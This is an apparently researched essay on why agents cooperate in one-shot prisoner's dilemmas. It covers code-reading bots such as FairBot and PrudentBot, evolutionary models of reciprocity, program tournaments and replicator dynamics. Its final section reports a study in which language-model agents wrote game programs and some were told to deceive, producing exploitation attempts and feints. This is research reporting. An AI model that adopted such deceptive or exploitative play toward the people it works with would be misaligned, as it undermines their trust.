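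The theories also disagree if the players are the programs. A causal agent defects because it can't change the code its opponent has already read. An opponent such as FairBot finds no proof that the agent cooperates, so it defects too, and both get 0. Someone choosing a program to play FairBot would do better with PrudentBot than with a causal agent. If this is an objection to causal decision theory, it also applies to modal UDT, which gets 0 against FairBot too. PrudentBot's results are therefore weak evidence for updateless decision theory, at least as modal UDT formalises it.

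Binmore demands that a rational player be able to exploit bad play, and PrudentBot meets this demand by defecting against CooperateBot. Someone who shares his view that cooperation in the dilemma is irrational could still object that submitting readable code is a binding commitment, and that players who can make such commitments are no longer playing the original one-shot dilemma.

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". They note that the players exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations, and that people's ability to read one another only very slightly resembles this. They claim to have shown that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

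## How can uncertainty make cooperation evolve in one-shot encounters?

People can't read one another's source code, yet many of them cooperate with strangers in one-shot games. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which many anonymous players give up real money to benefit a stranger they will never meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate more when the game is repeated, and their cooperation increases with the chance of another round.

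Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, explain cooperation in single encounters using only reciprocity and imperfect information. Natural selection can favour cooperation in repeated encounters, and an organism never knows for certain that an encounter won't be repeated. Other researchers explain cooperation in single encounters by a taste for fairness, or by competition between groups in which the more cooperative groups win.

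### Two kinds of mistake

An encounter is certain to be one-shot only once something rules out another meeting, such as the death of one of the participants. Before then, an organism has to judge from cues whether they will meet again. Someone who meets a stranger far from home will probably never see them again, whereas a person who has just married into the band will be around for years. Cues are imperfect, so any rule for interpreting them will sometimes be wrong.

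An organism that mistakes a single encounter for a repeated one loses what it gave up to do one favour, but an organism that makes the opposite mistake may lose every later exchange with that partner. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, give the example of a traveller who refuses to share a taxi with a stranger at the airport, then discovers at a job interview the next day that the stranger is the head of the department.

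To find out when cooperation is the better strategy, suppose that each act of cooperation lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. The encounter is repeated with probability p, and in a repeated encounter each round leads to another with probability w. The partner plays *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The organism can either play tit-for-tat too or always defect.

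1. In the first round, defecting saves c.
2. In every later round, two tit-for-tat players gain b - c each, while a defector and a tit-for-tat player both get 0.
3. A repeated encounter has w + w² + w³ + ... later rounds on average, which adds up to w/(1 - w).

Cooperating therefore pays when

p(b - c)w/(1 - w) > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a repeated encounter has nine later rounds on average, each worth 2 points. Cooperating risks 1 point to keep a chance p of gaining 18, so the organism should cooperate whenever p is more than 1/18, or about 5.6%.

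This makes defection the better choice less often than one might expect, even where most encounters are single. Suppose only 10% are repeated, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of "single" before the organism sees any cue. Defection is better only when the odds exceed 17 to 1, so the cue must be more than 17/9 (about 1.9) times as common in single encounters as in repeated ones. If half of all encounters are repeated, the cue must be more than 17 times as common.

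The calculation assumes that every partner reciprocates. Against a partner who always defects, a cooperator loses 1 point and gains nothing later. If only a fraction x of partners reciprocate, the expected gain falls to 18px and the threshold for p rises to 1/(18x), which is about 11% when half of partners reciprocate and 56% when a tenth do. When fewer than one partner in 18 reciprocates, no value of p is high enough. Uncertainty about the encounter can therefore extend cooperation from repeated encounters to single ones, but it can't start cooperation in a population of defectors.

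In this account, organisms cooperate because they might meet the same partner again, and they do not have to reason about how the partner decides. For timeless reasoners, by contrast, the condition for cooperation, r > c/b, depends on how likely the two players are to be running the same computation.

### What evolved in the simulations

Delton and colleagues tested the argument with simulated populations of 500 agents. In each generation, the program paired the agents at random and made each encounter either single or repeated. Each agent saw a cue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated encounters. The cue distributions for single and repeated encounters overlapped by 13% to 62%, depending on the run. An agent could then play tit-for-tat or always defect. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring on average, and 5% of offspring had a small mutation. Each run lasted 10,000 generations.

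The researchers varied the share of single encounters from 10% to 90%, the average length of repeated encounters from 2 to 100 rounds, and the benefit b from 1.5 to 10, with c fixed at 1. With three levels of overlap, this made 750 combinations, and they ran each one four times.

In the first set of simulations, the agents used the cue optimally. They knew the true share of single encounters, combined it with the cue by Bayes' rule, and classed each encounter as whichever type was more likely. Their probability of cooperating in encounters they classed as single evolved, starting near 0, the value that standard theory recommends. The table shows some results for b = 3 when half of all encounters were single. The threshold comes from the formula above, assuming that every partner reciprocates.

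| Chance that an encounter judged "single" is really repeated | Average length if repeated | Threshold for cooperating | Cooperation that evolved after the verdict "single" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 5.6% | 47% |

In all three rows the chance of repetition is above the threshold, so agents gained by cooperating even when they judged an encounter to be single, although most of those judgments were correct. According to the formula, an agent should either always or never cooperate after a given verdict, so the 47% in the last row is not ideal. Selection was probably too weak to drive it much higher, because the expected advantage in that row is less than 0.3 points, on top of a baseline fitness of 10 that every agent receives.

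In the second set, the agents always acted on their verdict. They evolved a threshold and judged an encounter "single" when its cue fell below it. When b was 3, half of encounters were single and overlap was at its middle level, the agents evolved to cooperate in about 60% of single encounters and defect in 1% of repeated ones. The formula gives similar figures, 66% and 0.8%, when repeated encounters average ten rounds.

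Delton and colleagues also ran both sets of simulations with accidental defections. An agent that meant to cooperate defected 5% of the time, and its partner then never cooperated again. Agents still evolved to cooperate in one-shot encounters, though noticeably less when 90% of encounters were one-shot.

Within the range tested, the difficulty of reading the cue had little effect. It accounted for 1.1% of the variation in results in the first set and 0.5% in the second, while the chance of another round, which makes a long relationship more valuable, accounted for 33% and 17%. But with a perfect cue, p would be 0 in single encounters and the agents would defect.

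Delton and colleagues put "irrationally" in quotation marks when they describe the evolved agents as cooperative. The agents do break the rule "if you believe that the encounter is single, defect", but that rule treats a belief held with 84% confidence as certain. An agent that maximised its expected payoff would also cooperate given a 16% chance that the encounter is repeated, just as people insure their houses while believing that they won't burn down. Zimmermann and Efferson (2016) describe such reciprocity as "unbiased" in their title, *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*.

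The theory is harder to apply to laboratory experiments. Experimenters tell players that they will never meet again, and most players say they believe it. On this account, a player who really put p at zero would have no reason to cooperate. Delton and colleagues answer that the beliefs people report can differ from the estimates that guide their behaviour. They note that a spoken promise of anonymity often fails to make players more selfish, while a procedure that visibly guarantees anonymity does. Their explanation seems plausible to me, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can observe those estimates directly.

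### What if a defector can make amends?

The agents in these simulations had only two options, one of which was to defect forever, whereas a person who has snubbed a new colleague would normally try to repair the damage. In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013; journal version 2014) rebuilt the model with the original researchers' help and gave the agents other options.

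His first population had the original two strategies, and his results matched the original ones. In the second, he replaced "always defect" with a strategy that defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. He called it DIMAS, after the thief who repents on the cross.

An agent loses much less by defecting in the first round if it then repents. Against a tit-for-tat player, the defection gains it 1 point. If there is a second round, the partner retaliates while the agent cooperates, so the agent gets -1 instead of 2 and loses 3 points. From the third round on, both players cooperate, as they would have done anyway. Cooperating from the start is therefore better only when 3pw > 1, or in general when pwb > c. The table gives the chance of repetition above which an organism should cooperate, with b = 3, c = 1 and partners who all play tit-for-tat.

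| Average length if repeated | If a defector never repents | If a defector repents in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 50% | 67% |
| 5 rounds | 12.5% | 42% |
| 10 rounds | 5.6% | 37% |
| 20 rounds | 2.6% | 35% |
| 100 rounds | 0.5% | 34% |

In the middle column, the threshold keeps falling as relationships get longer, because a defector loses the whole relationship. In the last column, it never falls below a third, because a defector who repents loses only one round. In Zefferman's simulations, the second population cooperated less in single encounters than the first.

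His third population had a more cunning repentant strategy, *Hesitant Grim*. It defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and then keeps cooperating until its partner defects, after which it defects for good. Zefferman also let 5% of the agents start with *tit-for-two-tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. These changes removed most of the cooperation in single encounters, in roughly the following way:

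1. When Hesitant Grim defects against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat retaliates in round two. Hesitant Grim takes offence and the relationship is over.
2. Tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection, so it keeps the relationship and earns more than tit-for-tat does. It spreads.
3. Against tit-for-two-tats, defecting in the first round saves 1 point and costs nothing later. Agents therefore need less and less evidence that an encounter is single before they open with a defection.

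Eventually agents defected against strangers in the first round, even when the cue strongly suggested a repeated encounter. Two Hesitant Grims still cooperate with each other from the second round on, so cooperation survived in long relationships.

Zefferman checked this against the case in which agents see no cue, which should favour cooperation most. When the alternative is to defect for ever, his formula for stable cooperation is the same as the one derived above. It holds in 217 of the 250 combinations of payoffs, lengths and shares of single encounters that he lists. (His table has both 237 and 85%, which don't agree.) When the alternative is DIMAS, the number falls to 160, and in the third population it is 0.

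Zefferman argues from this that natural selection would have favored a *norm psychology* in humans, an ability to learn and follow local customs, over a fixed tendency to cooperate. A repeated game has many equilibria, some cooperative and others not, so ancestral groups would have settled on different customs. An organism born to cooperate would do badly in a group where everyone opens with a defection. One that learned and followed the local custom would do at least as well as the born cooperator in every group. Cooperation could then spread because groups with cooperative norms earn more and outcompete the others.

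He also cites experiments in small-scale societies, where cooperation varies widely. A society's involvement in markets and how much its members gain by cooperating in daily life predicted people's choices better than their individual characteristics did. This pattern is expected if people learn how to treat strangers, but a single inherited rule could also produce different behaviour in different surroundings. None of the preprint's three populations contains learners, so the case for a norm psychology rests on comparing payoffs at different equilibria.

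Delton and Krasnow replied that Zefferman had replicated their result. In his less cooperative populations, an agent does best to defect in the first round even if it is certain that the relationship will be long, so it loses nothing by mistaking a repeated encounter for a single one. Their own model also produces defection in single encounters when cooperation fails to evolve in repeated ones. They wrote that they had claimed only that generosity evolves when a first defection leaves an agent worse off, not that long relationships always lead to generosity. They had assumed that reciprocity already existed and had not tried to explain its origin.

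I think the reply's logic is right, but it is also a large concession. The argument for generosity depends on a first defection doing lasting damage, which the original simulations guaranteed by making defectors defect forever. How much damage a first defection does to a human relationship is an empirical question that we can't settle with either model. The taxi example suggests the damage can be serious, but most people have also forgiven someone for a poor first impression.

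Limiting players to full cooperation or none is another simplification. *Super-additive cooperation*, a talk abstract from the University of Lausanne, reports that when players can choose how much to give, neither repeated encounters nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation on its own.

### When it takes effort to tell

People may also fail to use what they know about an encounter because thinking takes effort. Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, built this into an evolutionary model. An agent can follow its intuition and make the same move in one-shot and repeated encounters, or it can deliberate, find out which type of encounter it is in, and choose accordingly. Deliberating reduces the agent's payoff by an amount that varies from one encounter to the next.

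For an agent that cooperates by intuition, deliberation is useful only in single encounters, where switching to defection saves the agent c. Deliberating is therefore worth (1 - p)c on average. If half of encounters are single and c is 1, the agent should deliberate whenever doing so lowers its payoff by less than 0.5. If that reduction is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent will defect in half of its single encounters and cooperate in the other half, without ever believing that those encounters might be repeated.

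Bear and Rand found that selection favours either agents who always defect and never deliberate, or agents who cooperate by intuition but sometimes deliberate and defect. Selection never favoured agents who overcame a selfish impulse by thinking, so deliberation in their model only reduces cooperation with strangers. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* extends the model to populations where agents meet only their neighbours in a network.

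The claim that deliberation never helps depends on the distribution of the payoff agents give up to deliberate. In an abstract for the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), Stephan Jagau pointed out that Bear and Rand had made all amounts within a range equally likely. He and Matthijs van Veelen showed in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) that other distributions can favour agents who defect by intuition and deliberate to cooperate.

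For example, suppose that 5% of encounters are repeated and w is 0.9. With the payoffs used here, 5% is just below the threshold of 5.6%, so cooperating by intuition lowers an agent's payoff. But an agent that deliberates can cooperate only in repeated encounters, and if all its partners do the same, deliberating is worth 0.05 × 17 = 0.85.

- If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 85% of agents will then find deliberation worth paying for. With fewer partners cooperating, its value falls to about 0.72, so only 72% deliberate, and the decline continues until nobody does.
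- If most prices lie close to 0.4, nearly everyone keeps deliberating, because even a slightly lower value is still well above the usual price. Those who deliberate cooperate in repeated encounters and defect in single ones, while the few who face an unusually high price defect by intuition.

In both models, intuition can't distinguish the two types of encounter at all. If intuition can pick up some cues about the type, selection can also favour agents who cooperate more after deliberating.

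### Do people cooperate more when they have to hurry?

If human intuition is cooperative and deliberation undermines it, people should cooperate more in a one-shot game when they have little time to think. David Rand and his colleagues had reported this effect before the model existed, and they attributed it to learning rather than inheritance. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* summarises their view that people form cooperative habits because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and then carry those habits into the laboratory.

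In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues published the results of 21 laboratories repeating one of the original experiments, in which groups of four strangers could contribute money to a common project. Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Across all participants, the hurried group contributed 0.4 percentage points less than the others, which is practically no difference.

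However, about two-thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time rules, as the original study had done, the hurried group contributed about 10 points more. This removes people who weren't really under pressure, but it also undoes the random assignment. If generous people decide faster for some other reason, excluding slow answers from the hurried group leaves a more generous group, even if hurrying changes nobody's mind. The comparison that includes everyone avoids this problem, though it could miss a real effect because so many people missed the deadline.

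*Is intuition really cooperative?* reports an experiment designed to make participants keep to the time limit. Participants cooperated more under time pressure, and its authors believed this was the first such evidence from a group unconnected with Rand's. Unconnected groups had run 12 of the 27 earlier studies that manipulated decision time, and none of those 12 had found a positive effect.

Time pressure and distraction do not consistently increase cooperation. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand found that hurrying people made them cooperate more when the game was described as a competition, but not when it was described in the usual way. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure lowered cooperation in an anonymous one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It suggests that people need a moment to recognise that an unfamiliar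 game resembles everyday situations in which they would cooperate. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* found that people cooperated less when they had a second task to occupy their minds.

The time-pressure experiments have mixed results, so they only weakly support the idea that cooperation is the human default. Even a clear effect would not show whether the default came from genes, as in Delton and colleagues' account, or from local norms, as in Zefferman's.

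### Uncertainty about the partner

The fraction x in the threshold for cooperating is an average over all partners, so an organism that could work out which partners reciprocate would not have to rely on it. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, that tries to do this. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others want and believe.

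The agent values its own payoff in full and its partner's payoff in proportion to B, its estimate of the probability that the partner follows this same rule:

value = own payoff + B × partner's payoff.

In one of the paper's examples, a donor can give up 1 point to give the partner 3, as in the dilemma used here. Giving changes the value by 3B - 1, so the agent gives when B is more than 1/3. This threshold is again c/b, but for a different reason. A timeless reasoner expects to receive 3 points if the other player is running the same computation, while the Bayesian Reciprocator cares about the 3 points its partner gets.

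The agent begins with B at 0.5, so it gives to a stranger, then updates B by Bayes' rule. Suppose the only other types are *Selfish* players, who value only their own payoff, and *Altruistic* players, who value everyone's payoff equally, each with a starting probability of 25%. Suppose also that players make the wrong move by accident 2.5% of the time. If the partner first gives, B rises to about two-thirds, because a Reciprocator or an Altruist would have given. If the partner keeps the money, B falls below 5%, and the agent stops giving.

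A refusal isn't always a sign of selfishness, though. If Bob has just refused to help Alice, she might refuse to help him because she is a Reciprocator. Bob therefore has to consider what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. The researchers avoid this regress by having the agents keep track of what both have seen. Bob works out what an outsider would conclude from those observations and uses that as his model of Alice's beliefs.

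CliqueBot and the Bayesian Reciprocator both cooperate only with their own kind, but CliqueBot recognises them by their program text and the Reciprocator by their behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake this behaviour without acting as a Reciprocator would. That holds for the Selfish players in the simulations, who take the best payoff available in each game. But a selfish player who planned ahead could earn a partner's trust and then exploit it when no further dealings were likely.

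The researchers tested the agent in populations of ten, where every meeting was a newly generated game with different costs, benefits and numbers of options. Reciprocators became the most common type when the same pair played three or more games in a row, while Selfish players became the most common when pairs played fewer. In runs of nine games, Reciprocators remained the most common as long as players made the wrong move less than 30% of the time.

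They also entered the Bayesian Reciprocator in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and several other well-known strategies. Those strategies stopped sustaining cooperation once more than 10% of moves were accidental. The Bayesian Reciprocator was still the most successful at two to three times that rate, because it weighs a single defection against everything else it has seen. It is therefore more likely to excuse a defection by a partner with a long record of cooperation than one by a new partner.

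To study single encounters, the researchers made sure no two players met twice and varied the chance that everyone else could see what happened. When few encounters were visible, Selfish players took over. A Reciprocator starts with B at 0.5, so it gives to a stranger, and a Selfish stranger keeps the 3 points without consequence. When enough encounters were visible, Reciprocators took over. They could learn about future partners by watching them, and they spotted Altruists more quickly than in private games because Altruists kept helping players already known to be selfish.

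Cooperation in this setting survived even when more than 20% of moves were accidental, as long as enough encounters were visible. It was more sensitive to observers' mistakes. When two Reciprocators perceive the same act differently, they form different opinions of the person who did it, and each wrongly assumes that the other agrees. When observers misperceived at least 7.5% of acts, Selfish players took over even though everyone watched every encounter.

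## Do code-reading cooperators win when programs compete and evolve?

A program that nobody can exploit may still earn less than its rivals, because its total payoff depends on which programs it meets. Tournaments show which programs people submit when those programs can read one another's code. Evolutionary models show what happens when the programs that earn the most become more common.

### The 2013 tournament

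In 2013, the year that Barasz and colleagues announced PrudentBot, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. Each entrant submitted one program in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. Every program played every other program once, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector.

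*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries. The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Luck played a large part, since three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter therefore ran the tournament another 100 times. The table shows some of the entries.

| Entrant | What the program did | Score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
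| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random with equal chances | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with equal chances | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponent and tested it, but defected in every match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Defected against everyone except CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| nshepperd | Tried to find out whether its opponent would return cooperation | 25 | 26.55 |

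On average, Margaret Sy's program would have cooperated in about four of its 20 matches, but it cooperated in only one, and it had about a 7% chance of cooperating so rarely. In the reruns it fell to third place, behind two programs that hardly ever cooperated.

The scores also show roughly how often the programs cooperated. With these payoffs, each match gives the two players a total of 2 points, plus 1 for each player who cooperates. If every program had always defected, the 210 matches would have produced 420 points. The actual total was 617, so about 197 of the 420 moves were cooperative, or 47%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because every crash or timeout lowers the total by a point. If all 21 programs had cooperated with one another, each would have scored 40, one point more than the winner did.

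Several entrants had expected to face *MimicBots*, which usually run their opponent and copy its move, much as the ε-grounded FairBot does. They designed their programs to cooperate with MimicBots or to trick them. But many of the entries were much simpler. Seven programs cooperated with selbram's entry, which always defected. A commenter found that five of the seven would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, which nobody had entered.

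Random programs are also hard to predict by simulation, because they make a new random choice in the actual match. A MimicBot may therefore cooperate with a program that cooperated in the simulation but defects in the match.

The entry closest to PrudentBot was nshepperd's, which used simulations instead of proofs. nshepperd first included a test of how the opponent played against DefectBot, but removed it because other programs might punish him for exploiting CooperateBots. He later thought removing it was probably a mistake, because the field included three CooperateBots. The program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, so its low score is weak evidence about PrudentBot.

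The forum user tetronian2 organised a follow-up in 2014, with programs written in Haskell that could run one another but couldn't read one another's source code. Each pair played 100 rounds, and low scorers dropped out until the field could shrink no further. Eleven programs entered, and in 963 of 1,000 runs of the tournament, the same three reached the final and cooperated throughout it. All three simulated their opponents to find out whether defecting would provoke retaliation, and cooperated if it would. This is a much better result for cooperation, but in a repeated game a program can retaliate in later rounds without reading anyone's code.

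### The drift objection

A program can also do well at first and then lose its place as the population changes. A reader of the PrudentBot announcement argued that this would happen to FairBot. Suppose that programs with higher payoffs leave more copies, that copying sometimes introduces a mutation, and that programs meet at random. With the payoffs used in the rest of the examples (3, 2, 0 and -1), the argument goes as follows:

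1. Everyone is a FairBot and earns 2.
2. A mutation produces a CooperateBot. It also earns 2, against FairBots and against other CooperateBots, so selection doesn't remove it.
3. The share of CooperateBots can now rise or fall by chance, a process that biologists call *drift*. In a population of 100, a single mutant that does exactly as well as the others has a 1% chance of eventually replacing them all.
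4. A mutation produces a DefectBot. If CooperateBots make up a share x of the population, the DefectBot averages 3x. It does better than the others once x is more than 2/3.
5. The DefectBots multiply by exploiting the CooperateBots, and the population ends up defecting.

CliqueBots don't have this problem, because they earn 2 from one another, while a CooperateBot among them earns -1 and any other mutant earns at most 0. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, which makes it a poor partner for programs written by other people but also stops mutants from spreading. FairBot cooperates with a much wider range of programs, including some that are easy to exploit.

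DefectBots earn 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from FairBots, while FairBots earn 2 from both FairBots and CooperateBots. DefectBots therefore do better than FairBots only while there are more than twice as many CooperateBots as FairBots. Once DefectBots have driven out most of the CooperateBots, FairBots do better again, as the average payoffs below show.

| Population | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
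|---|---|---|---|
| 10% FairBot, 80% CooperateBot, 10% DefectBot | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 10% FairBot, 15% CooperateBot, 75% DefectBot | 0.5 | -0.25 | 0.45 |

DefectBots win outright only if the last FairBot disappears, and even then FairBots could return. A new FairBot among DefectBots earns 0, just as they do, and two FairBots earn 2 whenever they meet each other. The commenter called an equilibrium stable only if a player who deviates slightly does strictly worse, and a population of DefectBots fails that test too. So cooperation among FairBots can break down, but not necessarily permanently. A population might cycle between FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots, with the time spent at each stage depending on the population's size and mutation rate.

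### Does PrudentBot stop the drift?

Even a few PrudentBots make it harder for CooperateBots to spread, because a CooperateBot earns -1 against a PrudentBot. If a share p of the population are PrudentBots and the rest are FairBots, a CooperateBot averages 2(1 - p) - p, or 2 - 3p. When 10% are PrudentBots, a CooperateBot averages 1.7 and a FairBot averages 2.

But FairBots and PrudentBots earn 2 from each other and from their own kind, so chance can replace the PrudentBots with FairBots. CooperateBots can then spread as before. The commenter also made this point and concluded that starting with PrudentBots would not help.

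That conclusion is too strong. PrudentBot earns 3 from a CooperateBot where FairBot earns 2, so the mutants that threaten FairBots also raise PrudentBots' payoffs. If new mutations keep CooperateBots at 1% of the population, PrudentBots earn 0.01 more than FairBots on average, an advantage of about 0.5%. Chance would easily outweigh this advantage in a population of a few dozen, but much less easily in one of many thousands.

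PrudentBot also fails to punish some exploitable programs. Its second test can keep out CooperateBots, but programs can be exploitable in many other ways. JustBot, for example, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, and it passes both of PrudentBot's tests. JustBots can therefore spread by chance among PrudentBots. Once they make up more than two-thirds of the population, a program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot can invade, because it earns 3 from each JustBot.

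### Replicator dynamics

To study evolution without simulating every birth and death, theorists often use *replicator dynamics*. The model assumes a population so large that chance doesn't matter. Each program's share changes at the rate

share × (the program's average payoff - the population's average payoff).

In the first population in the table above, the overall average is 1.78. The CooperateBots' share changes at a rate of 0.8 × (1.7 - 1.78) = -0.064, and the DefectBots' share at 0.1 × (2.4 - 1.78) = +0.062. FairBots gain the remaining 0.002. The DefectBots keep growing until few CooperateBots are left, and then the FairBots overtake them. FairBots always recover in this model because a share can become tiny but never reaches 0.

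Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to test eight programs, some from the 2013 tournament, that can read each other's code in full. The table gives the payoffs when each program meets DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length.

| Program | Rule | Its payoff | DupocBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Always defect | 0 | 0 |
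| TitForTatBot | Copy the opponent's move against CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | Do the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot | -1 | 3 |
| OBot | Cooperate if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or another test program | -1 | 3 |
| CupodBot | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects | -1 | 3 |
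| DupocBot | Defect unless there is a proof that the opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 |

Despite its name, TitForTatBot plays only one round, so it responds to a simulated match and not to earlier moves.

### Which mixtures are in equilibrium?

Before running the dynamics, Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria in which each player picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random. They found 21 *extreme* equilibria, from which all the others can be built by mixing. These fall into three groups:

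- **Full cooperation:** 16 equilibria, in which each player gets 2. The players use DupocBot alone or mix it with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both.
- **Partial cooperation:** one equilibrium, in which each player picks CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate in 11/18 of matches (about 61%), and each averages 1.5.
- **Full defection:** four equilibria, in which each player gets 0. The players use DefectBot alone or pick it two-thirds of the time and OBot the rest.

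In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player picks DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of them. We can see where this figure comes from by letting c be the probability of CooperateBot and t the probability of TitForTatBot:

1. DefectBot averages 3c against the mixture. To keep this from exceeding 2, c can be at most 2/3.
2. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot. It gets 3 from TitForTatBot, because it defects against TitForTatBot but cooperates with CooperateBot in the simulation. So 2c + 3t can be at most 2.
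3. If c is 2/3, t can therefore be at most 2/9. DupocBot has to make up the remaining 1/9.

DupocBot is needed because the other two cooperators can both be exploited. It doesn't have to be common, though, since the equilibrium needs only enough DupocBots to make exploitation unprofitable. The 2/3 limit on CooperateBots is the same as in the drift objection.

### What the populations did

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs. All of them reached full cooperation, even though full defection is also an equilibrium. DupocBot survived in all 1,000 runs, with a final share of between 15% and 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 runs, and it was the only survivor in eight.

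They then varied the set of programs. Removing CupodBot changed nothing. Adding two "troll" programs, one that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and one that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. The troll that targets DupocBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot earns 3 from it while DupocBot earns 0. This can make DupocBot so rare that it hardly ever meets another copy of itself. Among DefectBots and OBots, it can earn points only from those meetings. In 23 runs, the population was still defecting when the simulation ended.

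When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and a related program, every population reached full cooperation again. CIMCIC, which the trolls don't target, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Cooperation was safer with two kinds of proof-based cooperator than with one.

Two outcomes in the original set depend on an assumption about proof length. DBot and EBot cooperate with DupocBot only because DupocBot defects against DefectBot after a failed search. Duclaux and colleagues assume that DupocBot can't prove this failure within its limit.

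This assumption helps DupocBot, which earns 3 from DBot and EBot because it fails to find the proof. If it found the proof, it would cooperate and earn 2. In that case, 959 of 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end. The claim that every population reaches full cooperation therefore depends on the unproved assumption.

The experiment does not test the drift objection. The model has no mutation, so a program that is missing at the start never appears. It also has no randomness, so the final shares of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot stay fixed. In a finite population, these shares would drift because all three programs earn the same payoff of 2. If CooperateBot's share rose above two-thirds, even a single new DefectBot could spread. A direct test would need to add both mutation and randomness.

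The random starting populations also help DupocBot, which begins with one-eighth of the population on average. A single mutant in a population of DefectBots would find it much harder to spread. The 23 runs that stayed at defection show how slowly DupocBot spreads when it is rare.

None of the evolving populations contained PrudentBot. If its proofs of failed searches are short enough, PrudentBot earns 3 from CooperateBot, 2 from DupocBot and 0 from TitForTatBot, which defects against it because it exploits CooperateBot. In a population of these three programs, PrudentBot can invade only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots. If the proofs are too long, PrudentBot does no better than DefectBot. In a 2021 note on their paper, Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that versions of their results for programs with limited resources had not yet been proved.

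### When language models write the programs

Few people took part in the forum tournaments, and many of them struggled with the programming language. Large language models can write code, so such experiments can now include many more programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand strategies written by other people, and then had models write their own.

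The reading test used 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers removed the comments and disguised the names in the code to prevent the models from relying on names such as "Tit For Tat".

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers disguised only the class names and 84% of the time when they replaced every name with meaningless text. Several weaker models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% on the original code. Models were less accurate with programs that made random choices, which also caused trouble for the code-readers in the 2013 tournament.

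This task is easier than playing against a program that reads code, because the opponent in the test always cooperates. The model never has to predict a program that is trying to predict it, as DupocBot must whenever it meets another DupocBot.

For the writing experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the model Kimi K2. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote Python programs that could read each other's code, and the programs then played ten rounds of a game. Each agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2.

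The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times and classified the strategies that appeared in the programs.

The agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures and did most of the direct imitation. Agents that only maximised their payoff combined exploitation with defence. The pattern was similar in both games.

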